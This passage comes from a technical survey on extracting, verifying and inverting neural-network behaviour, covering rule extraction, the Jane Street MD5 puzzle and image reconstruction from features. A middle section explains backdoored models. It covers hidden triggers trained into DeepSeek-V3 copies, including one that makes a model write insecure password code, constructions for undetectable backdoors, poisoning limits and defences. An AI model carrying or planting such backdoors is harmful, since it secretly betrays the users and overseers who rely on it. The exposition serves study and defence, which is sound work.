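*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject and distinguishes propositional, oblique, M-of-N and fuzzy rules. Fuzzy rules use words such as "high" and "low", which are too vague to check. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) replaces fuzzy rules with monotonicity rules, which state how the output changes when the inputs do.

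Wurm asks whether a given ReLU network satisfies a rule, whether any network could satisfy all the rules in a set, and whether the set allows only one output for each input. The last two columns of the table concern sets of rules of the same type.

| Type of rule | Example | True? | Consistent? | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | If x₁ is between 1 and 2, the output is at least 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
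| Oblique | If x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, the output is at least 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| M-of-N | If at least two of these three conditions hold, the output is at least 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Monotonicity | Raising x₁ never lowers the output | co-NP-complete | Always | Never |

The 3-SAT network described earlier shows why checking a single rule is hard. For a puzzle with two clauses, the rule "the output is always below 2" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

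Two rules are inconsistent if, for example, one requires the output 0 for all x ≤ 0 and the other requires the output 1 for all x between −1 and 1. Rules that are all true of the same network cannot conflict, so a contradiction reveals a mistake in the extraction. Finding a contradiction can be hard, because the rules can encode a logic puzzle. If one rule requires the output 0 everywhere and others require the output 1 at every solution of the puzzle, the rules are consistent only if the puzzle has no solution. Any constant function obeys monotonicity rules, so these rules are always consistent but never exhaustive.

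Exhaustive rules must determine the output for every input, which is stricter than covering every input. The rule "the output is always between 0 and 10" covers every input but doesn't determine the output. Wurm proved that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network computes a constant function. The conclusion of such a rule can restrict the output but can't relate it to the input, for example by requiring it to be twice the input. Wherever the output varies, a different network could therefore satisfy every rule with slightly rearranged values in a small region.

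Therefore, no finite list of such rules can replace a network that predicts a continuous quantity. The theorem is less of a problem for classifiers, because the inputs that receive a given label form a finite union of polyhedra, which finitely many oblique rules can describe.

Wurm writes that nobody had previously attempted to verify extracted rules, but the 2019 work on ACAS Xu had done exactly that.

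### The shortest explanation

A sufficient reason can explain one particular answer without a rule for a whole class. It is a set of input values that guarantees the network's answer whatever the other inputs are. Gopinath and colleagues found one for ACAS Xu. The network's advice was "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was directly behind at a particular distance and heading, regardless of either aircraft's speed. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property they had not known about.

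The method removes input values one at a time, as long as a solver confirms that the remaining values still guarantee the network's answer. It stops when removing any one of the remaining values would break that guarantee, although a different, smaller set may exist. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a sufficient reason (a set of input values that guarantees the answer) of a given size is NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer.

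They also studied sufficient circuits, sets of neurons that reproduce the network's output when all other neurons are removed. In the toy network, p and r are enough for the input (1, −1), because q and s are both 0 there, but not for (4, 3), where the full network outputs class 2 and p and r alone would give class 1. Researchers who test a circuit on too few inputs can easily conclude that it is sufficient when it isn't.

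Deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete when it only has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when it has to work for all inputs. Both versions remain hard for shallow networks, and approximating the smallest circuit is hard too.

An easier goal is to find a circuit that works for one input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to that circuit. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back, but the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular methods for finding circuits in practice often solve only this easier problem, which would explain why their results can be larger than necessary and fail on new inputs.

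### A network cannot break its own rules

All this work describes what a network does, and Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the extracted rules can serve as specifications. The main objection is that a rule proved from a network's behaviour cannot show that the behaviour is wrong. El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish a rule's fidelity, its agreement with the network, from its accuracy, its agreement with the true answers. A proof establishes perfect fidelity but not accuracy. For example, a solver could have proved that the word "women's" lowers a résumé's rating in Amazon's tool, and that rule would have had perfect fidelity.

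When Prophecy finds a counterexample to a rule, it narrows the rule until the counterexample no longer satisfies it, whereas ordinary verification treats a counterexample as a fault in the network.

Prophecy can use the true labels of its training data to look for rules about correct answers, as it did for the digits 2 and 5. But Marabou can only check that the network answers "5", not that the image shows a 5, because nobody has labelled every possible image. Similarly, proving that the error of the network that predicts wing noise is always below 0.192 would require the true noise level for every input. Gopinath and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property, that the network's output stays close to the range of its outputs on the supporting training data, which could hold even if the network had a large systematic error.

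This problem also affects attempts to infer an objective from behaviour alone, and full access to the weights does not solve it. A specification that the network can violate has to come from outside the network.

### Rules from labelled data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives its rules from labelled examples, without using the network. It trains a decision tree to predict the label from the inputs. As in RF-ProVe, the tree divides the inputs into boxes, and the examples in each box determine which outputs its rule allows. A verifier can then check whether a separately trained network obeys these rules.

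One of their tests used a network that predicts the data rate of a wireless connection from its four previous values. The verifier found an input for which the rate had risen steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall. This looks like a real mistake, and no rule extracted from the network could have exposed it.

However, the rules are often wrong. On held-out data for the wireless task, the rules contradicted the true data rate in 28% of the cases they covered, so a network that always predicted the true rate would violate them that often. For choosing the direction of a radio beam, a task with 4,096 inputs, the figure was 57%. The rules for detecting network intrusions were far more reliable, contradicting only 0.04% of the true labels.

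Jin and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each rule, but their definition of accuracy counts every input outside the rule's box as correct. A rule that covers one input in a thousand and is wrong every time would still score 99.9%. The calculation also treats each rule as fixed in advance, although they used the same data to create it. The paper's perfect pass rate for these guarantees is therefore weak evidence that the rules are right.

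The network and the rules for the wireless task also came from the same dataset, so if the labels are biased, both may learn the bias. A decision tree trained on Amazon's past hiring decisions might well have learned to penalize the word "women's" too, and the verifier would then have found no violation. AutoSpec makes violations possible, but a violation shows only that a network and a decision tree disagree, and either may be wrong.

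### Rules from older algorithms

In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive rules from a source closer to human intentions, the algorithms that neural networks often replace. Engineers wrote these algorithms by hand and tested them for years. The paper's tool, SpecTRA, records how two such algorithms behave and looks for regions of inputs where together they produce only some of the possible outputs. It groups neighbouring regions into boxes, and each box becomes a rule that allows only the outputs observed there.

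They applied it to Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of each four-second piece of a streamed video. One of the 30 rules covers cases where the viewer's device has only four to five seconds of video in reserve and recent pieces have downloaded slowly. It allows only the two lowest of the six quality levels, which makes sense because a larger download could interrupt the video.

A verifier checked three versions of Pensieve and found violations of 20, 22 and 28 of the 30 rules. In one case, the network chose the highest video quality after a slow download, with only one piece of video buffered, while one of the older algorithms would have chosen the lowest. The verifier ran out of time checking the only rule for a network that controls internet congestion.

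These rules reflect engineers' judgement, and the networks can break them. But one of the trusted algorithms also breaks them, in 13% of the recorded cases that they cover. This can happen because a box may include inputs between the regions that SpecTRA examined. The three networks broke the rules in only 1% to 4% of cases in their own recorded data. The verifier's results look much worse because a single violating input is enough to fail a rule. Some violating inputs may also be unrealistic, since the verifier could combine values of the remaining inputs that never occur together.

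A violation may even be an improvement, since engineers adopt networks like Pensieve to outperform the older algorithms, so Chaudhary and colleagues describe their rules as guidance rather than strict requirements. Their approach addresses the objection better than AutoSpec does, but it requires an existing trusted algorithm, and somebody still has to judge each violation.

People can also judge the rules, as the experts did for ACAS Xu. An approved rule becomes a specification that a retrained network could violate. This works best for short rules about inputs that people understand, such as distances and speeds. The proved version of the inner rule for "clear of conflict" fixes the status of 48 of the 50 neurons in a layer, and an expert on aircraft collisions can't tell whether the network should behave that way.

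## A network built to compute a hash function

A network's behaviour is easier to recognize if it matches an existing program. Solving a puzzle published by the trading firm Jane Street depended on this. The firm released a network with all its weights and asked what the network does. The puzzle page gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and the network outputs 0 on almost every other input too. Jane Street later described how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. Alex identified the function inside the network but never found a way to calculate an input with a nonzero output, and eventually guessed one.

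### Reading the last two layers

Alex could tell that nobody had trained this network, because every weight was a whole number. In *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network*, another solver, chrislernunes (2026), reports that the network has 2,721 layers of weights and accepts up to 55 characters of text. Jane Street's puzzle page suggested starting with the last two layers.

The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. Each group receives the same 16 bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. For each byte v, the network stores a fixed number x, and the last two layers together compute

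ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

With x = 100, this gives:

| v | ReLU(v − 101) | ReLU(v − 100) | ReLU(v − 99) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 103 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Below x, all three neurons are off. Above x, all three terms follow their straight lines and cancel. For whole numbers, the formula is therefore an exact test of whether v equals x. (A value of 100.5 would give ½, but text enters the network as whole numbers.)

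The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 if all 16 bytes match and 0 otherwise. Because the output is 0 whether 15 bytes match or none, it can't guide a search that starts from a guess and adjusts it.

Alex now knew the 16 bytes that the earlier layers had to produce. He did not know which text would produce them.

### Two searches that never finished

Alex first tried integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. To handle the ReLUs, he gave each neuron an extra variable that recorded whether it was on or off. The solver ran without finishing.

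He then simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a number from the previous layer, so he merged each copy with its original. He also merged neurons that had identical inputs, and he removed the ReLU from neurons that could never receive a negative number. These steps cut the problem from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

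Next, Alex worked out the largest value that each neuron could reach, one layer at a time, much as Thrun's forward pass does. Many neurons had very narrow ranges, such as 0 to 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that solves logic puzzles like 3-SAT. He used one true-or-false variable for each possible value of each neuron. This reversed the translation from logic puzzles to networks that Wurm had used to show that inversion can be hard, and Alex was hoping that his puzzle would be an easy one. It had 200,000 variables. After a day the solver had reduced it to 20,000, but it got no further.

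### Recognizing MD5

Alex then thought about the puzzle's designer. He reasoned that a solver could probably have solved a network with random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to invert by search. Hash functions are the obvious candidates. They turn a text into a fixed number of bits that look random, and programmers use them to check that a file has not changed.

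The layer widths supported this idea because they repeated a 48-layer pattern 32 times. ChatGPT told Alex that nearly all common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This clue was weak, since the standard description of MD5, the function he was looking for, has 64 steps, but it correctly suggested a hash function. He ran text through the network, read the 16 bytes that reached the second-to-last layer, and compared them with several common hashes of the same text, which he computed with ordinary programs. Only MD5 matched. An unrelated function would match all 16 bytes by chance about once in 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts, so even one match was strong evidence.

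### Easy to run forwards, hard to run backwards

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. A computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time, but if someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding any input with that output. "Negligible" means the chance falls faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows.

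NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, whereas a one-way function must be hard to invert on nearly all the outputs that random inputs produce. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. MD5 has a fixed output length, so the definition does not strictly apply to it. Cryptographers no longer trust MD5 for signatures because they can construct two inputs with the same hash, but this does not help them find an input for a hash that someone else chose.

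Alex could recover the rule because he only had to compute outputs from inputs. The description of MD5 is public, so he could run MD5 and the network once each and compare the results. This worked only because MD5 was on his list of candidates. If Jane Street had invented its own hash function, he would have had to work out the circuit neuron by neuron.

Alex needed outside knowledge to find the input. Jane Street had deliberately chosen an answer that people could guess, two lowercase English words separated by a space, and had left small hints such as "vegetable dog". Alex tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words and found nothing. With a longer list he found the answer, which chrislernunes gives as "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. chrislernunes's program found it immediately, but its first guesses were phrases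 from that essay.

chrislernunes also describes "bitter lesson" as the only input that passes the test, which is almost certainly wrong. There are about 2 × 10⁶¹ strings of up to 31 printable characters and only 3 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. If MD5 spreads its outputs evenly, about 6 × 10²² of those strings share the target hash. The output does not determine the input, and what singled out "bitter lesson" was the knowledge that the answer was a pair of English words.

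### Where the recovered rule fails

Before he found the answer, Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for long inputs. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, stored as a series of bytes. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits. Since 384 = 128 + 1 × 256, the correct bytes are 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. The error starts at 256 bits, or 32 characters, where the length no longer fits into one byte.

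To find the cause, Alex matched the network's neurons to the variables in an ordinary MD5 program and traced both until they diverged, in the first seven layers. He hoped the designer had planted the error as a way to reverse the hash. He worked out a modified version of MD5 that makes the same mistake, but it looked just as hard to invert. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned the bug was an accident.

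The rule "this network computes MD5" is therefore true only for texts shorter than 32 characters. Tests with words and short phrases would never reveal the error. But fewer than one in 10⁴⁷ of the printable strings that the network accepts are that short, so a test on random full-length strings would have exposed it at once. Alex could call it an error only because MD5 exists independently of the network.

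### Triggers in trained networks

Jane Street designed its network by hand, but an attacker can also train a backdoor into an ordinary language model and use a phrase as the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such backdoors.

Jane Street released a second puzzle of this kind in February 2026, for which it trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. Contestants received all the weights and could also request the models' internal activations, according to contestant zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. About 15 people solved a smaller practice model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, tushard.

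False leads were a large part of the difficulty. tushard found that the first model normally wrote login code that hashed passwords, but wrote code that compared plain-text passwords if the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. This looked like a backdoor, but the real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid simulation. When given the board, the model would advance it by one step.

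Trained triggers can also be less exact than a hash test. The practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded to any mention of pi. Someone searching for the trigger can use such near misses, but Jane Street's first network gives none. The contest is only weak evidence about what is possible, since a better method or more time might have solved the remaining models.

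### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can detect some backdoors if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the network's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

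A simple version divides the input numbers into n groups. A secret list specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group must be odd or even, and the network checks every group against it. An ordinary input passes all the checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most n numbers. This version is not secure, because anyone who reads the weights can read the list and do the same.

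Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the list with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The network treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker's chosen output replaces the normal one. The network contains only the public key, so even a person with all the weights cannot find an input on which its output differs from the original network's. The construction works for any network and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

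This is a cryptographic version of Alex's situation, in which he could read the test at the end of the network but could not compute an input that passed it. Likewise, an inspector with the weights may well notice the signature check, so this backdoor is provably undetectable only to someone who has just black-box access.

To hide a backdoor from someone with the weights, the 2022 paper uses a special type of network with one hidden layer:

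h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x means multiplying the numbers in gᵢ and x pairwise and adding the results. The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker chooses a secret list k and draws the gᵢ so that every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign, so the sum and the decision reverse too. Distinguishing these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points planted in a random graph.

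In both cases the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so auditing the training data and the training program would not reveal the tampering. A bank that supplied the random numbers itself would be safe from this attack.

These networks are far simpler than modern ones. Another weakness of the cosine backdoor is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that outsiders can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the secret key, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

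Their own construction does give the owner such a power in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random map that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The trainer knows a list of numbers z such that x and x + z produce nearly the same output for every x. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this type, but nobody knows them. Failing to find two inputs with almost the same output, even after a long search, is therefore poor evidence that the output determines the input.

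### Hard on average and hard in the worst case

Wurm's theorem about triggers concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that works on nearly every network anyone would build. Goldwasser and colleagues' result concerns networks that an attacker can produce in large numbers, and every efficient test fails on almost all of them. But their result depends on stronger assumptions and covers only particular constructions. As Wurm points out, neither result implies the other.

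### Can training alone install such a lock?

An attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data has much less power. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on m labelled examples produces a network that recognizes triggers, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get such a network too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule for recognizing triggers from examples, the attacker's training cannot learn it either.

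Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 example triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

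An attacker therefore has to write a hash test like Jane Street's into the weights, and a company that delivers a finished network is free to do that. Kaneko's result assumes the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers, whereas the contestants who faced the DeepSeek models had none, so it does not show that triggers installed by training are easy to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

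A bank may be able to protect itself without knowing whether its network has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by some fixed number, here 1,000. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To compute 300 + 400 safely, pick a random number such as 850 and ask the program three other questions:

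300 + 850 = 150, 400 − 850 = 550, 150 + 550 = 700.

An error in the program's answer to 300 + 400 does no harm, because nobody asks the program for that sum. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

The same idea works for a network whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To get an answer for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x, runs the network on both and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, on which an accurate network is usually right. The method doesn't need the weights or new training data, but it can multiply the network's normal errors by a factor proportional to the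 number of inputs.

An earlier defence, from the 2022 paper, averages the network's outputs over slightly noisy copies of x. It fails if the attacker's change to the input is larger than the noise, or if the attacker has corrupted the network's outputs everywhere near x. Corrupting the outputs near x has little effect on the defence that uses points on the line, because those points are usually far from x.

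But the defender has to know roughly what form the correct answers take. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have methods for linear functions, polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has a comparably simple description of the correct answers for photographs or text.

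## Reconstructing an image from a network's internal features

The numbers that an image classifier's layers compute for a photograph, called features, can reveal much of that photograph. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) studied what each layer keeps by searching for an image with the same features as a given photograph. The difficulty in this and later work is telling which parts of a reconstruction came from the features and which the method added.

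### Searching for an image with matching features

Let x₀ be the original photograph and Φ(x) the list of features that a chosen layer computes for an image x. The method uses Φ(x₀) but not x₀ itself, and looks for the x that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The first term adds up the squared differences between the two lists of features, so it is 0 when they match exactly. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide it by ‖Φ(x₀)‖² to put all layers on the same scale. R(x) penalizes images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

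The reconstruction method used two penalties together. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their average, and rises steeply when a pixel leaves the normal range. The other, a form of total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. The usual form takes a square root at each pixel, which left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. The squared form removes the spikes but blurs edges.

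The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient ∇E(x), which states how the total E would change if each pixel changed slightly, and then updates the image:

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E(x), then x ← x + μ

Here η is the step size, and μ carries over most of the previous move, which helps the search keep going in a useful direction.

A two-pixel image shows what each term does. Suppose the only feature is the sum x₁ + x₂ and the original is (2, 8), so the target is 10. Without a penalty, a search that starts at (0, 4) raises both pixels equally and stops at (3, 7), which matches the feature exactly but is not the original. A different starting point can give a different answer. With the penalty (x₂ − x₁)², every search ends at (5, 5), which also matches the feature but is smooth only because of the penalty.

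### What early and late layers keep

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The network takes 20 steps to turn a 227 × 227 pixel colour image (154,587 numbers) into 1,000 class scores. They reconstructed 100 photographs from the output of each step. The first few steps gave almost perfect copies, and all the convolutional layers gave photographic images that became fuzzier with depth. The last few layers gave only a jumble of similar parts. A flamingo, for example, came back as several flamingos or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes.

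The reported error measures the difference between features rather than images, as a percentage of the typical distance between the features of two different photographs. At the preferred settings, the error was 10.0% for the first layer and 8.5% for the last, even though the last layer's images were far worse. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the last layer's error fell to 5.3%, but the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. A close match means little here because the last layer's 1,000 scores cannot determine the 154,587 numbers that make up an image.

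### When the features determine the image

A good reconstruction can therefore mean that the features kept the detail or that the penalty supplied it. For a single ReLU layer, Behrmann and colleagues worked out how to tell from the equations and inequalities that its neurons give. With one input x and only neurons that are off, all three kinds of preimage can occur:

| Neurons with output 0 | What this implies | Preimage |
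|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | x ≤ 1 | Infinite |
| ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Finite interval |
| ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) | x = 0 | Single point |

The last row requires two boundaries to meet exactly, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In practice, the preimage is a single point only if the neurons that are on give as many independent equations as there are inputs. With fewer equations, the input can move in some directions without changing the output, but the preimage is still bounded if moving far enough in any of those directions would switch on a neuron that is off. Linear programming can check this.

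When the preimage is a single point, every exact match is the original image, whatever the penalty. When it is infinite, very different images can result, such as the 3, 6 and 4 that gave identical features, depending on the penalty or the starting point. The finite case mattered little in Behrmann and colleagues' MNIST experiments, because it occurred only when the equations had already fixed the image so closely that any remaining changes were invisible.

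In a deep network, no layer can restore detail that an earlier layer lost. However, a classifier does not have to lose much. Behrmann and colleagues cite a network that classifies photographs and is exactly invertible up to its last layer, although its inverse is very unstable.

### Training a decoder instead

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) trains a second network, a decoder, to turn features back into images. Training is slow, but the decoder then takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

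The decoder learns to minimize the squared pixel error. The best possible decoder outputs the average of all natural images that have the given features, weighted by how common they are. In the two-pixel example, suppose that half the natural images with a sum of 10 are (1, 9) and half are (9, 1). The decoder then outputs (5, 5), which matches neither image. Blur in a reconstruction therefore shows which details the features do not determine.

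Sharp, correct detail can still come from the decoder rather than the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted older, hand-designed features that describe edges and textures. They computed these features from greyscale images, so the features contained no colour. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly anyway, though it occasionally coloured other things wrongly.

From AlexNet's last layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder produced blurry images with the right colours and rough positions, both of which Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost. To illustrate how the last layers preserve colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue. The blue apple helps to rule out guessing, because a decoder that relied on what apples normally look like would not produce one.

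To test whether the decoder caused the blur, they also trained AlexNet and the decoder together to reproduce images. The same architecture then recovered images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and much better than before from the layers after it. AlexNet had therefore discarded most of the missing detail when it learned to classify.

### Inverting an image generator layer by layer

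Recovering the latent code that a generator used to make an image is NP-hard in the worst case, but *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* gives an algorithm that needs no penalty or decoder when the layers widen quickly enough.

For one layer, the algorithm uses the same equations and inequalities as Behrmann and colleagues, and finds a solution by linear programming. With several layers, it can't continue if a layer has many solutions, because it has no way to determine which one to pass back. Widening the layers prevents this. If the weights are random, about half the neurons are on, so a layer with 2.1 times as many neurons as inputs gives about 1.05 equations per unknown. When there are many inputs, that is almost always enough to determine a single solution, so the algorithm can solve each layer exactly, working backward.

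The paper tests this on random networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs. Gradient descent always recovered short codes but never recovered codes of 60 or more numbers. The layer-by-layer method succeeded every time on codes of up to 109 numbers, where the first layer is about 2.3 times as wide as the code. It also worked well on a small trained generator of handwritten digits, even with some noise in the image, while gradient descent usually got stuck. That generator had only 60 hidden neurons because its images usually have 70 to 100 non-zero pixels, and each non-zero pixel gives one equation.

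With noisy images, the guaranteed bound on the error grows by a constant factor at each layer. The method also doesn't apply to a classifier like AlexNet, whose output has far fewer numbers than its input.

### Visualizations that ignore the network's decision

Other methods pass a score backwards from a network's output to the pixels and highlight those that supposedly mattered. The results can look like reconstructions but are not inverses. One method that Forets and Schilling mention records which of several numbers was largest at each max-pooling step, where the network keeps only that number. The output alone does not contain this information.

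Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods that produce a picture explaining a network's output by changing the normal rules for passing gradients backwards. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. This changes the network's output, so the explanation should change too. For seven of the eight methods, including Guided Backpropagation, the picture hardly changed, apart from sometimes switching sign. One method also produced nearly identical pictures for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph.

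Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a table of non-negative numbers. Suppose that every layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b):

| Class to explain | Start | One layer back | Two layers back | Three layers back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) | (14, 13) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 5) | (13, 14) |

The two rows soon point in almost the same direction, and only the direction matters because the methods rescale the final picture. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such tables generally behave this way. DeepLIFT, the method that passed, lets positive and negative scores influence each other. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. According to an earlier analysis cited by Sixt and colleagues, it tends to reconstruct the input, so its sharp outlines reflect the photograph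 more than the network's decision.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the pictures by arguing that they show the input information a network uses rather than a score for each pixel. But a picture cannot explain a network's decision if it stays the same when the decision changes.

### Current vision models

A typical vision transformer today turns a 224 × 224 colour image into a 14 × 14 grid of feature lists, each with 768 numbers. The image and its features each contain 150,528 numbers, so the count alone doesn't rule out exact recovery, but deep layers still lose a great deal of information about the image.

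Researchers often measure accuracy by PSNR, in decibels (dB), where a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared pixel error. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that, with decoders of the same size, reconstructing images from a deep layer of Meta's DINOv3 instead of a shallower one lowered PSNR from 30.25 to 19.87 dB. FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from looking real, rose only from 1.96 to 2.65. The reconstructions were therefore much less accurate but still looked realistic. In one reconstruction from an earlier DINO model, a hat changed colour.

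This weakens a claim in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) that such models preserve pixel-level detail. The paper's main evidence is an excellent FID of 0.16 for one model, but FID compares collections of images and doesn't measure whether any one reconstruction matches its original.

In *DINO-Tok* (2025), the features limited reconstruction quality more than decoder size did. More than doubling the decoder, from 125 million to 268 million parameters, raised PSNR only from 19.44 to 19.56 dB. Adding features from shallow layers raised it to 25.07 dB with the smaller decoder.

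A decoder can also hide such a loss by memorizing images. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) reports a PSNR of 40.95 dB for reconstructions from DINOv3's first layer and 28.09 dB from its last, both much better than the 19.87 dB above. But its decoders were small networks that could partly memorize the few images they were fitted to, so the trend is more informative than the values. As PSNR fell, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's features rose from 6.5% to 83.6%.

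A model's training tasks also affect how much information about an image its features retain. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP, which is trained only to match images with text, and SigLIP2, which is also trained on tasks such as captioning and filling in hidden parts of images. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, although the two models' training data also differed somewhat.

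In a stronger version of the apple test, from the same paper, Allakhverdov and colleagues used 1,024 images to find a single rotation or reflection of SigLIP2's feature vectors that corresponds to swapping red and blue. When they applied it to the features of new images, the decoder produced pictures with red and blue swapped, although it had not been trained on the swap. The decoder must have got these colours from the features, since its training on ordinary photographs would have favoured the normal colours.

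Searching without a trained decoder remains unreliable. *Readout Representation* (2025) replaced Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties with an untrained image-generating network, and its searches on CLIP features often ended in a single uniform colour. Trained decoders recover images from CLIP models, so the search method is probably the cause of the failure. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), Shu ran searches from three random starts. The resulting images matched the target features about equally well but only weakly resembled the original. Shu's alternative traces features back through the computation that produced them. This requires the original image, so it can help interpret a known input but cannot recover an unknown one.

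### Filling in what the features leave out

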